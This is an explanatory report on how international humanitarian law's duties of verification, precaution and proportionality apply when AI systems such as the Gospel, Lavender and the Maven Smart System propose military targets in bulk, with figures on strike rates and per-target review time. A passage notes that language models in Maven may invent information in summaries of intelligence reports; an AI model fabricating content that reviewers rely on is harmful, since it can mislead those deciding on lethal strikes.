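# Legal assessment of each attack when AI produces targets in large numbers

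## What the law requires before each attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. It binds all sides, whoever started the war. Before every attack, those who plan or decide on it must check that the target is lawful, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians as far as they can, and hold back if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain.

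Some armed forces now use AI decision-support systems for part of this work. These programs analyse data and give people information or recommendations, but do not order strikes themselves. One kind of output is a proposed target, a person or object that the software suggests attacking but that nobody has yet approved. Software can propose targets faster than staff can examine them individually, so it matters how much examination the law requires for each target and who must do it.

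The main written source of the rules on attack is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Articles 48 to 52 and Article 57 contain most of these rules.

### What counts as an attack

Article 49 defines attacks as “acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence”. A defender who shells an advancing column is therefore carrying out an attack. Adding a name to a target bank (a list of targets that an army prepares in advance) is not an attack, because it involves no violence. Most of the detailed duties in Article 57 apply to attacks, so an army must fulfil them for each act of violence and cannot do so just by keeping a careful list.

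The definition doesn't specify how large one attack is. A single missile could be an attack, and so could a night's raid by forty aircraft on one airfield. States and scholars disagree about how far a commander may look to the "attack considered as a whole" when weighing the military advantage, a dispute that mostly concerns harm over a campaign. Article 51 of the Protocol does set one limit on grouping targets: it classes as indiscriminate any bombardment that treats several clearly separated and distinct military objectives in a town as one. The rule covers bombardment and not the assessment of targets, but an army that must aim at objectives separately will find it hard to justify having assessed them only as a group.

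### Lawful targets, and what to do in doubt

Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, parties must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected “unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities”. Many current wars are between a state and an armed group. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its casebook that in these wars a party may target fighters, and may target civilians only while they are directly participating in hostilities.

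Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A house where fighters store rockets can pass this test on Monday and fail it on Thursday if the rockets are gone and nobody plans to bring more. An object's category is therefore rarely enough to determine whether it passes.

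If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol also requires the attacker to consider that person a civilian. If there is doubt whether a home, school or place of worship is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers these presumptions, so a program's confidence score has no fixed legal meaning. Someone has to decide what a score of, say, 80 per cent means for a particular person, given the evidence.

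### Constant care, verification and the choice of weapon

Article 57 opens with a duty to take constant care to spare civilians “in the conduct of military operations”. Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the ICRC writing in his own name, points out in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that “military operations” is wider than “attack”, since it includes troop movements and other activity before combat. He also argues that the duty has legal force of its own. If he is right, an army probably owes constant care while it fills its target bank, and while it chooses and adjusts the software that helps to fill it. That last step is an inference from the breadth of the words, and the drafters of 1977 did not address it.

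Verification is the duty to do everything feasible to confirm that one may lawfully attack the target. An attacker who checks properly and is still wrong has not broken this duty. Quéguiner nonetheless reads it strictly. In his view, an army need not own advanced reconnaissance equipment, but it must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it. If in doubt, it must obtain more information before it attacks, and a raid on “mere suspicion” violates the principle of distinction. If time has passed between the decision and the strike, the attacker must update the information, which matters a good deal when target lists are old.

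Quéguiner's test case is the 2003 war in Iraq. Citing a Human Rights Watch investigation, he describes strikes on senior Iraqi figures in which US forces used satellite phone intercepts to find their targets. Tracing a phone does not necessarily locate its owner. He finds such strikes hard to reconcile with the principle of distinction, which he reads as requiring an attacker who targets a particular individual to know for certain that person's name and function. That reading is stricter than anything Article 57 spells out, and the words “everything feasible” leave room for a less strict one. The problem he identifies with phone tracing also affects software, since much automated analysis infers a person's identity or location from a device.

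Besides verifying the target, planners need to know what surrounds it. Otherwise they cannot estimate civilian harm.

Attackers must next choose the means and methods of attack, meaning the weapon and how to use it. In that choice they must take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm, “and in any event” to minimise it. Quéguiner gives practical examples. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied countries on days when the workers were away. In 1991, pilots attacking bridges in Iraqi cities were advised to fly along the length of the bridge, so that a bomb dropped too early or too late would fall in the river and miss the houses on the bank. Precautions of this kind depend on somebody having looked at the particular target.

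Lawyers disagree about whether an army that owns precision weapons must use them. Danielle Infeld, whom Quéguiner quotes, held in the early 1990s that the law of war does not prescribe which weapon to use against a given target and that proportionality is the only constraint. Quéguiner replies that the article separately requires all feasible precautions in the choice of means. On his reading, a state need not buy the most precise weapons, but it must use them if it has them and using them is practical. His reading fits the text better, because Infeld's would leave the separate duty with almost no effect. Advocates of AI decision support can make a similar argument for requiring the use of software that does improve checking.

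Attackers have two further duties. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several objectives would yield a similar military advantage, they must choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians, which requires comparing the objectives with one another.

### Proportionality, and the duty to stop

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm “excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated”. Harm means deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, alone or combined. Both the harm and the advantage are judged by what could reasonably be expected before the attack. If a commander reasonably expected a building to be empty but a family had entered unseen, their deaths alone do not make the attack disproportionate.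 A commander who expected excessive civilian deaths and attacked anyway has broken the rule, even if the civilians happened to be away.

“Excessive” has no numerical value. Expected civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage varies from target to target. Ten expected civilian deaths might be lawful in a strike on a headquarters that is directing an offensive, and plainly unlawful in a strike on one off-duty rifleman. This is the main reason the judgement is hard to make for many targets at once. NATO's manual *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) requires the commander to decide, even within approved levels of collateral damage, whether the expected harm is excessive against the advantage that “engagement of each target” offers. The manual also has staffs use a collateral damage estimate, a technical approximation of likely casualties and destruction,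 but describes it as an aid that does not replace the commander's judgement.

Finally, the attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one, that it enjoys special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. On 14 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft had already struck a convoy several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, since Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in columns that large. According to Quéguiner, NATO suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, learned that the convoy mixed civilian and military vehicles, and called off the attacks. He approves of the suspension but adds that the planners could still be liable, because they should have had these doubts before the first wave.

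The same duty applies to the people who carry out the strike, however carefully headquarters approved it. In another of Quéguiner's examples, a tank driver has orders to fire on a bridge and sees that fleeing civilians have taken shelter beneath it. Some commentators would leave criminal responsibility with those who gave the order, arguing that a driver cannot see the military gain from the whole operation. Quéguiner agrees that the driver cannot see this, but holds that he must at least suspend fire, let the civilians leave or ask for confirmation.

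### Who must do this, and how well

The people “who plan or decide upon an attack” must verify the target, choose the weapon and judge in advance whether the attack would be proportionate. The duty to cancel an attack is not assigned to anyone in particular, which is one reason to read it as covering everyone down to the pilot.

It is less clear how far down the ranks the planning duties go. In a roundtable paper on precautions from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021), a speaker reports that some states have declared that certain precautions apply only at a given level of command and above. The speaker sees no reason to read that limit into the Protocol, and places the duty on whoever has the authority and the practical capability to take the precaution. On this view, a junior officer who approves proposed targets at a screen counts as a person who decides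 on an attack. Quéguiner describes a chain of liability in which people at each level answer for their own part. The intelligence service answers for unreliable information, and the decision-maker answers for a wrong decision based on reliable information if the cause was incompetence, negligence or bad faith. The Protocol does not forbid anyone in the chain from using software, but they cannot shift the blame to it, since a program is not a party to the conflict or a member of a party's forces.

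The law requires as much effort as is “feasible”. NATO interprets this as what is practicable, or practically possible, in all the circumstances at the time, using all the information reasonably available. Those circumstances include military and humanitarian considerations and the time available. When a rocket launcher is about to fire, a twelve-minute assessment may be all that is feasible. It is a separate question whether twelve minutes is all that is feasible when the army created the time pressure itself by choosing to strike two hundred other targets that day.

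Courts and military lawyers then judge the decision by the standard of the reasonable military commander, asking whether a competent commander, acting in good faith in the same situation and with the information then available, could have reached the same conclusion. The standard allows for honest error and some difference of opinion, and it excludes hindsight, but it does not protect a commander who avoided finding out. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003, it based the proportionality test on a reasonably well-informed person who makes reasonable use of the available information. Under NATO's similar approach, those who carry out an engagement rely on the facts available to them and on those that they “should reasonably have obtained”. A reviewer who never opened an available surveillance feed therefore cannot plead ignorance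 of what it showed. The plea is much stronger if the feed did not exist or nobody could have watched it in time.

### The United States, Israel and customary law

The United States and Israel, two of the states whose targeting practice attracts most attention, are not parties to the treaty. According to the encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it as of June 2025, but the United States signed in 1977 and never ratified, and Israel has not signed. Both are still subject to customary law, the rules that come from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it.

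Analysis of customary law usually starts with a study that the ICRC published in 2005. Milanovic and Sivakumaran, in *Assessing the Authority of the ICRC Customary IHL Study*, describe it as the product of almost ten years' work, with 161 short rules and a second volume of supporting practice. The ICRC matches the duties of Article 57 to Rules 15 to 21 of the study, so in its view the duties of constant care, verification, choice of means, proportionality, cancellation, warning and choice of the least dangerous objective bind even states that never joined the Protocol. Israel's Supreme Court applied distinction and proportionality as customary law in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings.

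The study is strong evidence of custom but is not law, and governments dispute parts of it, most clearly the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. In a reservation printed in the NATO doctrine of 2021, the United States denied that customary law contains any such presumption for persons or objects, and argued that it may demand more certainty than combat allows. But in July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to have commanders presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The reservation therefore does not reliably indicate later American policy, though it shows that the question was unsettled quite recently.

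The Protocol covers wars between states, while much modern targeting is directed at armed groups. Károly Végh, a Hungarian military lawyer, reports in *A Five-Step Legal Assessment in the Joint Targeting Process* that courts and many scholars regard the rules on attack as essentially the same for both kinds of conflict, though others doubt that the rules transfer so directly. The practical difference seems small for distinction, precautions and proportionality.

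### Legal judgement and legal review

The duties described so far do not mention lawyers, but Article 82 obliges states to ensure that legal advisers are available, "when necessary", to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on applying the treaty. No treaty rule requires a lawyer to approve or even see each strike beforehand.

Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University, interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other military personnel with targeting experience, focusing on the United States and Israel. He summarises the findings in *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, published in November 2021 by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, West Point. He observes that Article 82 does not define “necessary” or “appropriate”, and that close legal review of targets is relatively recent. In Vietnam, American commanders kept lawyers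 out of the rooms where they made targeting decisions. Lawyers first systematically vetted planned air targets in the First Gulf War of 1990–91. A former Israeli military lawyer told him that in the 1990s a lawyer at an operational planning meeting was “unheard of”.

Practice now goes well beyond the treaty. In the reservations to the NATO doctrine, the United States says its own doctrine requires intelligence staff, operations staff and a legal adviser to review targets. NATO itself requires a legal assessment before any engagement, covering military necessity, distinction, proportionality and precautions. But the commander makes the decision, with the lawyer only advising. Lawyers interviewed by Jones described commanders who sought something close to permission from them, but he also documents a strike in Afghanistan where the commander went ahead after the adviser warned that nobody had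 positively identified the target and that children were present. The vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians. This testimony comes from interviews, many with unnamed people, and is better evidence of how lawyers experience the work than of how often these things happen.

A strike that no lawyer reviewed can be lawful if the commander verified the target and weighed the harm. If nobody verified the target, a lawyer's approval does not make the strike lawful. Reports that an army removed lawyers from its process, or kept them in it, are therefore only indirect evidence about compliance. Direct evidence would show whether someone with the legal duty made the judgement for that attack.

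### One target through the joint targeting cycle

Western forces organise these judgements in a procedure called the joint targeting cycle, which in the American and NATO versions has six phases. Suppose that an enemy army appears to be keeping shells and fuel in a warehouse at the edge of a town. (Végh's own illustration is also an enemy supply system.)

In phase 1, before anyone has mentioned the warehouse as a target, the commander sets objectives, such as making the enemy unable to supply its front line. Lawyers determine which body of law applies to this enemy in this place, and the rules of engagement, the force's standing orders on when it may use force, are drafted. NATO notes that such guidance may be stricter than IHL but never more permissive.

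Phase 2 is target development. Analysts identify the warehouse, fix its location and describe its function and significance. Software that proposes targets is used mainly at this point, to flag the building from truck movements or rank it above others. The legal question is whether the warehouse is a military objective, which requires that its present use contribute effectively to military action and that destroying it now offer a definite advantage. Someone also checks the no-strike list of protected places. A validation board, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, then accepts or rejects the target. Végh treats this validation as one of the most important moments for the legal adviser. He also warns that planners at this stage can let the broad effect they want (“disrupt supply”) stand in for the definite advantage that the law requires from destroying this building.

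Validation puts the warehouse on a list but does not yet permit anyone to bomb it. NATO states that calling something a "target" does not mean forces may lawfully engage it.

In phase 3, specialists match a weapon to the building. If there are flats across the road, for example, the staff estimate the blast, then check whether a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse or a strike at a different hour would lower the expected toll. This is how they routinely carry out the duty on means and methods, and it gives them the estimate of civilian harm they need for the next decision.

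In phase 4, the decision rests with the commander or whoever else holds strike authority, the power at a given rank to approve an attack. That person weighs the expected harm to the people in the flats against the value of destroying these shells this week, then approves, changes or drops the strike. The doctrine calls for formal records of the decision-making and any advice, especially in phases 2 and 4. These records would be the best evidence of how much thought went into a target, but outsiders seldom see them.

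In phase 5 an air squadron receives the order, studies the target again and flies the mission. The crew must still confirm that they have the right building, and this is the phase where the duty to cancel or suspend an attack has its most practical use. If they see a crowd queuing for food at the warehouse door, they stop the attack and report it.

In phase 6, assessment, staff measure the damage, track civilian casualties and may recommend hitting the warehouse again. A second strike is a new attack. By then the people in the flats may have fled or taken in neighbours, and half the shells may be gone, so the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage weighed in the proportionality judgement may both have changed.

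The cycle described here is doctrine, so it is evidence of what NATO instructs its staffs to do but not of what a particular cell did in a particular case. NATO excludes close combat from the procedure. Israel is not a NATO member and has its own process.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The warehouse is a case of deliberate targeting, in which staff develop and validate a known target and then schedule the strike or hold it on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets that the force did not expect or located too late to schedule, and wants to strike within the current period of operations, usually the present 24 hours. NATO doctrine still requires staff to develop and validate an unexpected target, but they do it faster.

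Deliberate targeting can take weeks or months and dynamic targeting minutes or hours, according to Jones's article for the Lieber Institute. A military official told him about a special operations headquarters in Baghdad where each adviser held a table-tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. The commander authorised the strike once every paddle showed green, which sometimes took seconds. The lawyers Jones interviewed were confident in the intelligence behind planned targets but often admitted serious gaps for dynamic ones. Hurried review was already common before AI entered the discussion. Jones puts the dynamic share of targets in the campaign against Islamic State that began in 2014 at about 85 per cent, though he cautions that American strike data are hard to divide in this way.

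The legal duties are the same for planned and emerging targets, but fewer precautions are feasible against an emerging target because the launcher will fire or the vehicle will drive off. Quéguiner accepts quick analysis of emerging targets against preset criteria, provided that it leaves room for practical precautions. He cites Human Rights Watch's finding that in Iraq in 2003 the assessment of collateral damage usually worked rather well for planned targets and poorly for emerging ones. Targets that software proposes in bulk do not fit neatly into either group. Many are buildings or people that the army could strike today or next week, which makes them candidates for the slower procedure used for planned targets. If the army uses the quick procedure because there are so many of them, it cannot justify its haste on the usual ground that the target is about to disappear.

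## How software produces targets in large numbers

Armies want software that proposes targets because searching for them by hand is slow. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, Abraham (2024) quotes a 2021 book published under a pseudonym. He identifies its author as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The author complained of a “human bottleneck” in finding new targets and then in approving them. Software that only speeds up the search leaves people with more proposed targets to approve.

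Outsiders know these systems through officials who promote or defend them, officers who spoke anonymously, and counts of strikes. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that nobody without access to Israel's systems can fully check the reports about them. The same is true of the American system.

### From raw data to a proposed target

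To produce targets, an army first collects satellite and drone images, intercepted calls, informants' reports, captured documents and public posts. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) lists roughly these sources in a public account of its data tools.

The next step is fusion, which means working out which records concern the same person, place or event. In the earlier example of the suspected shell warehouse at the edge of a town, a satellite photograph shows trucks at the gate, an intercept places a supply officer's phone in the street, and a captured delivery note gives the street's name. Each item is weak evidence alone. Fusion software attaches all of them to one record for the building, which then stands out from its neighbours. The software can also attach them wrongly. If the officer has given his phone to a cousin, the record contains a false link, and every later calculation relies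 on it.

A program can then pick out the building by detection or by scoring. In detection, an image model marks an object of a type it has learned to recognise, such as a truck or a missile launcher. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the American system, said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that this is hard because the object may cover as few as three pixels. At one early point Microsoft reduced the categories to people and vehicles, which do not distinguish a fighter from a child. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the American system correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time in early tests, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Manson cautions that early results do not represent today's algorithms.

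In scoring, a model uses many features to calculate how closely a person or building resembles known examples. The score looks like a percentage, but unless someone has checked the scores against reality, a score of 80 does not mean that 80 out of 100 people with that score are fighters.

Staff then set a cut-off score and ignore whatever falls below it. The program ranks the rest, for example by score, importance or how soon the target may move. The candidates then enter a workflow (a shared queue that passes each one to the next person who must act on it) or go into a target bank for later use.

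### How the cut-off sets the length of the list

Suppose a program scores 500,000 adults from 0 to 100, and 10,000 of them are fighters. All the numbers here are invented.

| Cut-off score | People listed | Fighters among them | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4,200 | 4,000 | 200 |
| 80 | 8,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| 70 | 13,000 | 8,500 | 4,500 |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 triples the length of the list, with no change in the software, the data or the population. The proportion of civilians on the list rises from about one in 21 to more than one in three. Of the 5,000 people added between 80 and 70, 3,500 are civilians, a much higher proportion than on the list as a whole. Even at the lowest cut-off, the program lists fewer than 1 per cent of all civilians, but they make up a large part of the list because they vastly outnumber fighters in the population.

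With a cut-off as high as 90, the program misses 6,000 of the 10,000 fighters, so an army under pressure to find more targets has a military reason to lower the cut-off. In a real war, nobody has the figures in the two right-hand columns. The staff see the list grow, but they can learn which people on it are fighters only by investigating the names.

### The Gospel

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) is an Israeli system first used operationally in the 2021 Gaza war. The European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed, 2025) describes it as a tool for profiling fixed targets such as buildings. According to the IDF, it combines separate datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to examine more closely. The analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides separately whether to strike.

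+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, several of whom spoke anonymously. They described automatic recommendations to attack targets including private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad lived. One former officer said a person looks over each target before an attack but need not spend long on it. Another source, from the directorate that prepares targets, said staff felt judged by how many targets they produced.

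The IDF's descriptions of its targeting software have changed in emphasis. On 2 November 2023 its spokesperson credited the Gospel with “the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace”. By June 2024 the IDF was insisting that its tools cannot select or generate targets on their own. Both descriptions can be true if “targets” in 2023 meant suggestions that analysts still had to work up. *Israel’s Targeting AI*, a sceptical early commentary from RUSI, allowed for that arrangement, with software flagging areas of interest and people creating the target. This would still speed up production a great deal. How thoroughly each suggestion is checked depends on what the analyst does next. The IDF's account gives the rules for that step but no record of how staff followed them.

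### Lavender

Three people familiar with Israel's systems told the *Washington Post* that Lavender dates from 2020 and scores how likely a person is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, according to a summary in The Jerusalem Post. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changing address and phone number, or being mentioned in Hamas files could raise the score. Civilians under bombardment also move house and change phones, so at least some of these signs probably become less informative once a war starts. Fortune (2024), relaying +972's investigation, reports that almost everyone in Gaza received a score from 1 to 100.

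The systems overlap more than the usual division between systems for buildings and systems for people suggests. The same three people described the Gospel as an umbrella system that took in estimates from other algorithms and that analysts could query. In this way, a suspect's score can lead to the suspect's home.

Abraham's investigation is based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, along with their homes, for possible air strikes. The figure counts suspects, not people killed. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* quotes one officer as saying that the system reached this number “at its peak”, which implies that the list was shorter at other times. The officers also said that in the first weeks the army let staff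 adopt the list without examining the reasons for each entry, and one said he spent about “20 seconds” checking each name.

*Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence*, a news report relaying +972's work, repeats accounts from officers who said staff could deliberately lengthen the lists. They described changing Lavender's inputs so that it would add names. One officer said he had put some 1,200 new targets into a separate tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. If that is accurate, the demand for strikes determined how many people were considered as targets.

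The IDF rejects this description. In its reply to the *Guardian*, it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denied that the database was a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. In its June 2024 account, the IDF added that a person's presence in the database cannot be the sole basis for identifying him as a lawful target.

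The IDF's denial that Lavender is an approved attack list fits much of the testimony. The officers described people treating the program's output as if it had already been approved, but did not say the program had legal power to approve anything. The IDF cites its directives, which are good evidence of what analysts were supposed to do. Its denial that any system predicts membership is harder to accept, because the *Washington Post* described a likelihood score. The *Post*'s sources may include some of Abraham's, but together the two investigations make a reasonably strong case that the scores exist. There is less evidence, from fewer people, of how routinely staff relied on the scores without further checks.

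Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Officers told Abraham that Lavender made errors in about 10 per cent of cases, a figure based on a sample check. That average does not show how reliable Lavender was for the names nearest the cut-off.

### The Maven Smart System and its language models

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Its main product today is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that includes AI models from several other firms. Manson compares the display to Google Earth and describes a map covered in white dots, each showing its coordinates and elevation, what is there, and whether it is friendly. She reports that the system has more than 25,000 accounts across the US military.

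Maven covers more of the targeting cycle than Lavender is reported to cover. A Newsmax explainer describes a Pentagon demonstration in which an official turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow. The software compared the available aircraft and weapons and gave a commander options. Maven therefore helps match weapons to targets in phase 3 as well as search for targets in phase 2. Israel has also automated some of this matching. *Seek and destroy*, a Ynetnews article from autumn 2023, describes an app that immediately assigns bombs, missiles or shells to targets.

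Maven also contains large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. A few weeks into the 2026 war with Iran, Newsmax reported that Maven used Claude, a model from the company Anthropic, and that the Pentagon was looking for a replacement after a dispute over limits on its use. By June the Pentagon was telling a court that Maven used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The published accounts mostly describe the language models as an interface that lets many more people question the system without specialist training. They don't establish that a language model chose any particular building to strike.

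A language model can affect a target file even when it is used only as an interface. Just Security warns that generative AI sometimes invents information or citations and presents them as authentic. A reviewer who reads only the model's summary of twenty intelligence reports may not notice a sentence that none of the reports supports.

### Five different things called a target

News reports use the word “target” for at least five things, and the totals differ greatly depending on which one they count. Suppose software detects nine trucks and three sheds at the warehouse site. An analyst combines these twelve detections into one proposed target, the supply depot, and the commander approves it. Planners then choose four aim points, the exact spots at which they will direct weapons. Aircraft bomb the depot in two strikes, one on Monday and one on Wednesday. The depot would add twelve to a count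 of detections, four to a count of aim points, two to a count of strikes, and one to a count of either proposed or approved targets.

Politics also affects the choice of word. Manson reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States sent the Ukrainians “points of interest”, which contained everything short of a target, because it did not want to count as a direct participant in the war. In one case the Ukrainians hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after receiving its location.

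None of these counts exactly matches the number of attacks, which is the unit the law assesses. The number of strikes comes closest, but one reported strike may involve several attacks. The number of detections is the least close, and a large number need not mean that an army skipped any legal judgement.

### Output in Gaza

The best-known comparison comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff. He said in a 2023 interview, Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 war, he said, its new Targeting Directorate generated 100 a day, and the army attacked half of them.

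On its face that is a 730-fold increase, but only part of it can be due to software. The directorate consists of hundreds of officers and soldiers as well as AI. The comparison is also between a whole year and a few days of war, when sensors and analysts are busiest. And 50 a year cannot cover everything Israel used to attack, since +972 Magazine reports that it struck 3,400 targets in 22 days in the war that began in 2008. JNS reports that Kochavi made a much smaller claim at a conference, where he said the army now produced as many targets in one or two months as it used to produce in a year. That would be a six- to twelvefold increase.

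The number of targets struck gives a sense of scale for these claims. The Gaza totals below are from +972 Magazine, whose 2023 figure came from the IDF spokesperson. The Iran total is from the US administration, as reported by Democracy Now! Each daily average is the total divided by the number of days.

| Campaign | Targets reported struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, from December 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
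| Gaza, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| Gaza, 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| Gaza, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| Gaza, to 10 November 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |
| Iran, to 31 March 2026 | 11,000 | 32 | 344 |

Israel struck more targets a day in 2012, before it had the Gospel software, than in 2021, when it did. In short wars, the size of the air force and its orders evidently mattered more than the speed of the software. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the air force, striking 100 to 200 targets a day, had run out of militarily valuable ones after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021.

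The 2023 campaign was faster and did not run out of targets. Software probably contributed, but so did broader criteria. A security official told +972 Magazine that in earlier operations the army had not regularly marked the homes of junior Hamas members for bombing, but could now mark the home of any military operative. Broadening the criteria lengthens a target list, just as lowering a cut-off score does. Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

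In *Seek and destroy*, Ynetnews puts the directorate's output at about 150 targets a day, roughly a third of Israel's strike rate. The other strikes could have been on the several thousand targets already in the bank, targets from other units, or targets hit before. The article is also inconsistent about whether 12,000 is the number of targets identified, as in the headline, or the number struck, as in the text.

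### Output in the 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. Manson says that the United States announced that it had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Just Security instead writes that US forces reportedly “selected” more than 1,000 in that period, ten times what they could process before Maven. Forces could take several days to strike the targets they selected on the first day. Newsmax cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as saying that the pace was 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The administration's total stood at 11,000 on 31 March. At 300 a day, another week of strikes would take it above 13,000.

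The most formal statement is sworn testimony from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's head of AI. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports that the US Department of Justice filed it on 15 June 2026 in a lawsuit, to defend gas turbines that power an xAI data centre. Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* quotes his central claim, that Maven had allowed US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 “distinct targets” within 96 hours.

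Stanley counted munitions, which became "strikes" in eWeek's headline and "missiles" in that of Sheera (2026), *US Military Used Musk's Grok AI to Fire 2,000 Missiles at Iran*. Both headlines also credited Grok instead of Maven, the system it is part of. Stanley's numbers give about one weapon per target. By comparison, Israel said it had dropped 6,000 bombs in the first five days of the 2023 Gaza war, and it counted 2,687 targets. The Pentagon may have counted individual aim points as targets, since a large base normally needs more than one weapon, but the quoted sentence does not make this clear.

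Testimony under oath deserves more weight than a remark to reporters, but the government was using this testimony to argue that cutting the data centre's power would harm national security, so it had a strong reason to stress how much the software mattered. The figure is also less remarkable than the headlines suggest, because 2,000 targets in 96 hours is 500 a day, the top of the range that the think tank gave for the campaign's ordinary pace.

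### How much of the Iran tempo was due to AI

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made the boldest claim for the software in a Bloomberg interview that Democracy Now! rebroadcast. He said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 Iraq war, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By his figures, the working time per target fell by a factor of more than a thousand. Sankar sells the product, and he did not specify what work the one person did. His claim is easier to believe if that person was matching weapons to targets that other people had already located and studied.

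His comparison also shows that planners could prepare a thousand targets without such software if they had enough time. The United States and Israel chose when to begin the war, and air bases, factories and headquarters do not move. Much of the opening day's list could therefore have come from files that analysts had built up over years. A reported strike on a school in a former military building, amid warnings about outdated intelligence, suggests that at least some of those files were old. Software also does not create the aircraft, bombs and tankers that had to be in position before the first night.

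The drop from about 1,000 targets on the first day to 300–500 a day fits this explanation, in which a prepared stock came first and a slower flow of new or revisited targets followed. It would also fit an opening surge of aircraft that no air force can sustain. AI probably contributed more to the later flow, when staff had to find mobile launchers, process fresh images and pair each target with a weapon quickly. Manson, who has studied Maven for years, says only that the first day's tempo was “not exclusively down to AI”. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on Maven's performance.

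A firmer estimate would require knowing how many Iranian targets were already in American files before the war and how many were first proposed by software after it began. Neither figure is public. On the available evidence, most of the first day's list came from earlier preparation, and AI mainly helped US forces use the list quickly and keep adding to it.

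## How much review time each target gets

Review time is the time that staff spend examining one proposed target before anybody approves it. For a whole headquarters, the average is a simple division:

average review time = available reviewer hours ÷ number of proposed targets

If a headquarters has to review 1,000 targets in a day, about as many as the United States reported striking on the first day of the Iran war, and a lawyer spends an hour on each, the work takes 1,000 lawyer-hours. Spread over 24 hours, that requires about 42 lawyers on duty at all times. At 20 minutes per target, it requires about 14.

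| Time per target | Hours for 1,000 targets | Lawyers on duty around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 42 |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 14 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 4 |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1, for less than one shift |

These are people at their desks. On 12-hour shifts, 42 desks need 84 lawyers, and more once anybody gets a day off.

If software increases the number of proposed targets and the staff stays the same size, the average review time per target falls in proportion. An army can maintain the average by adding reviewers, or by leaving some proposals unexamined and not striking them.

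### What the average hides

Analysts may do much of the work before the war. If they have studied an air base for two years, it may need only a ten-minute check for recent changes on the night of the strike. Dividing the hours worked that night by the number of targets struck would then greatly understate the scrutiny each one received. This matters for Iran, where much of the first day's target list probably came from older files.

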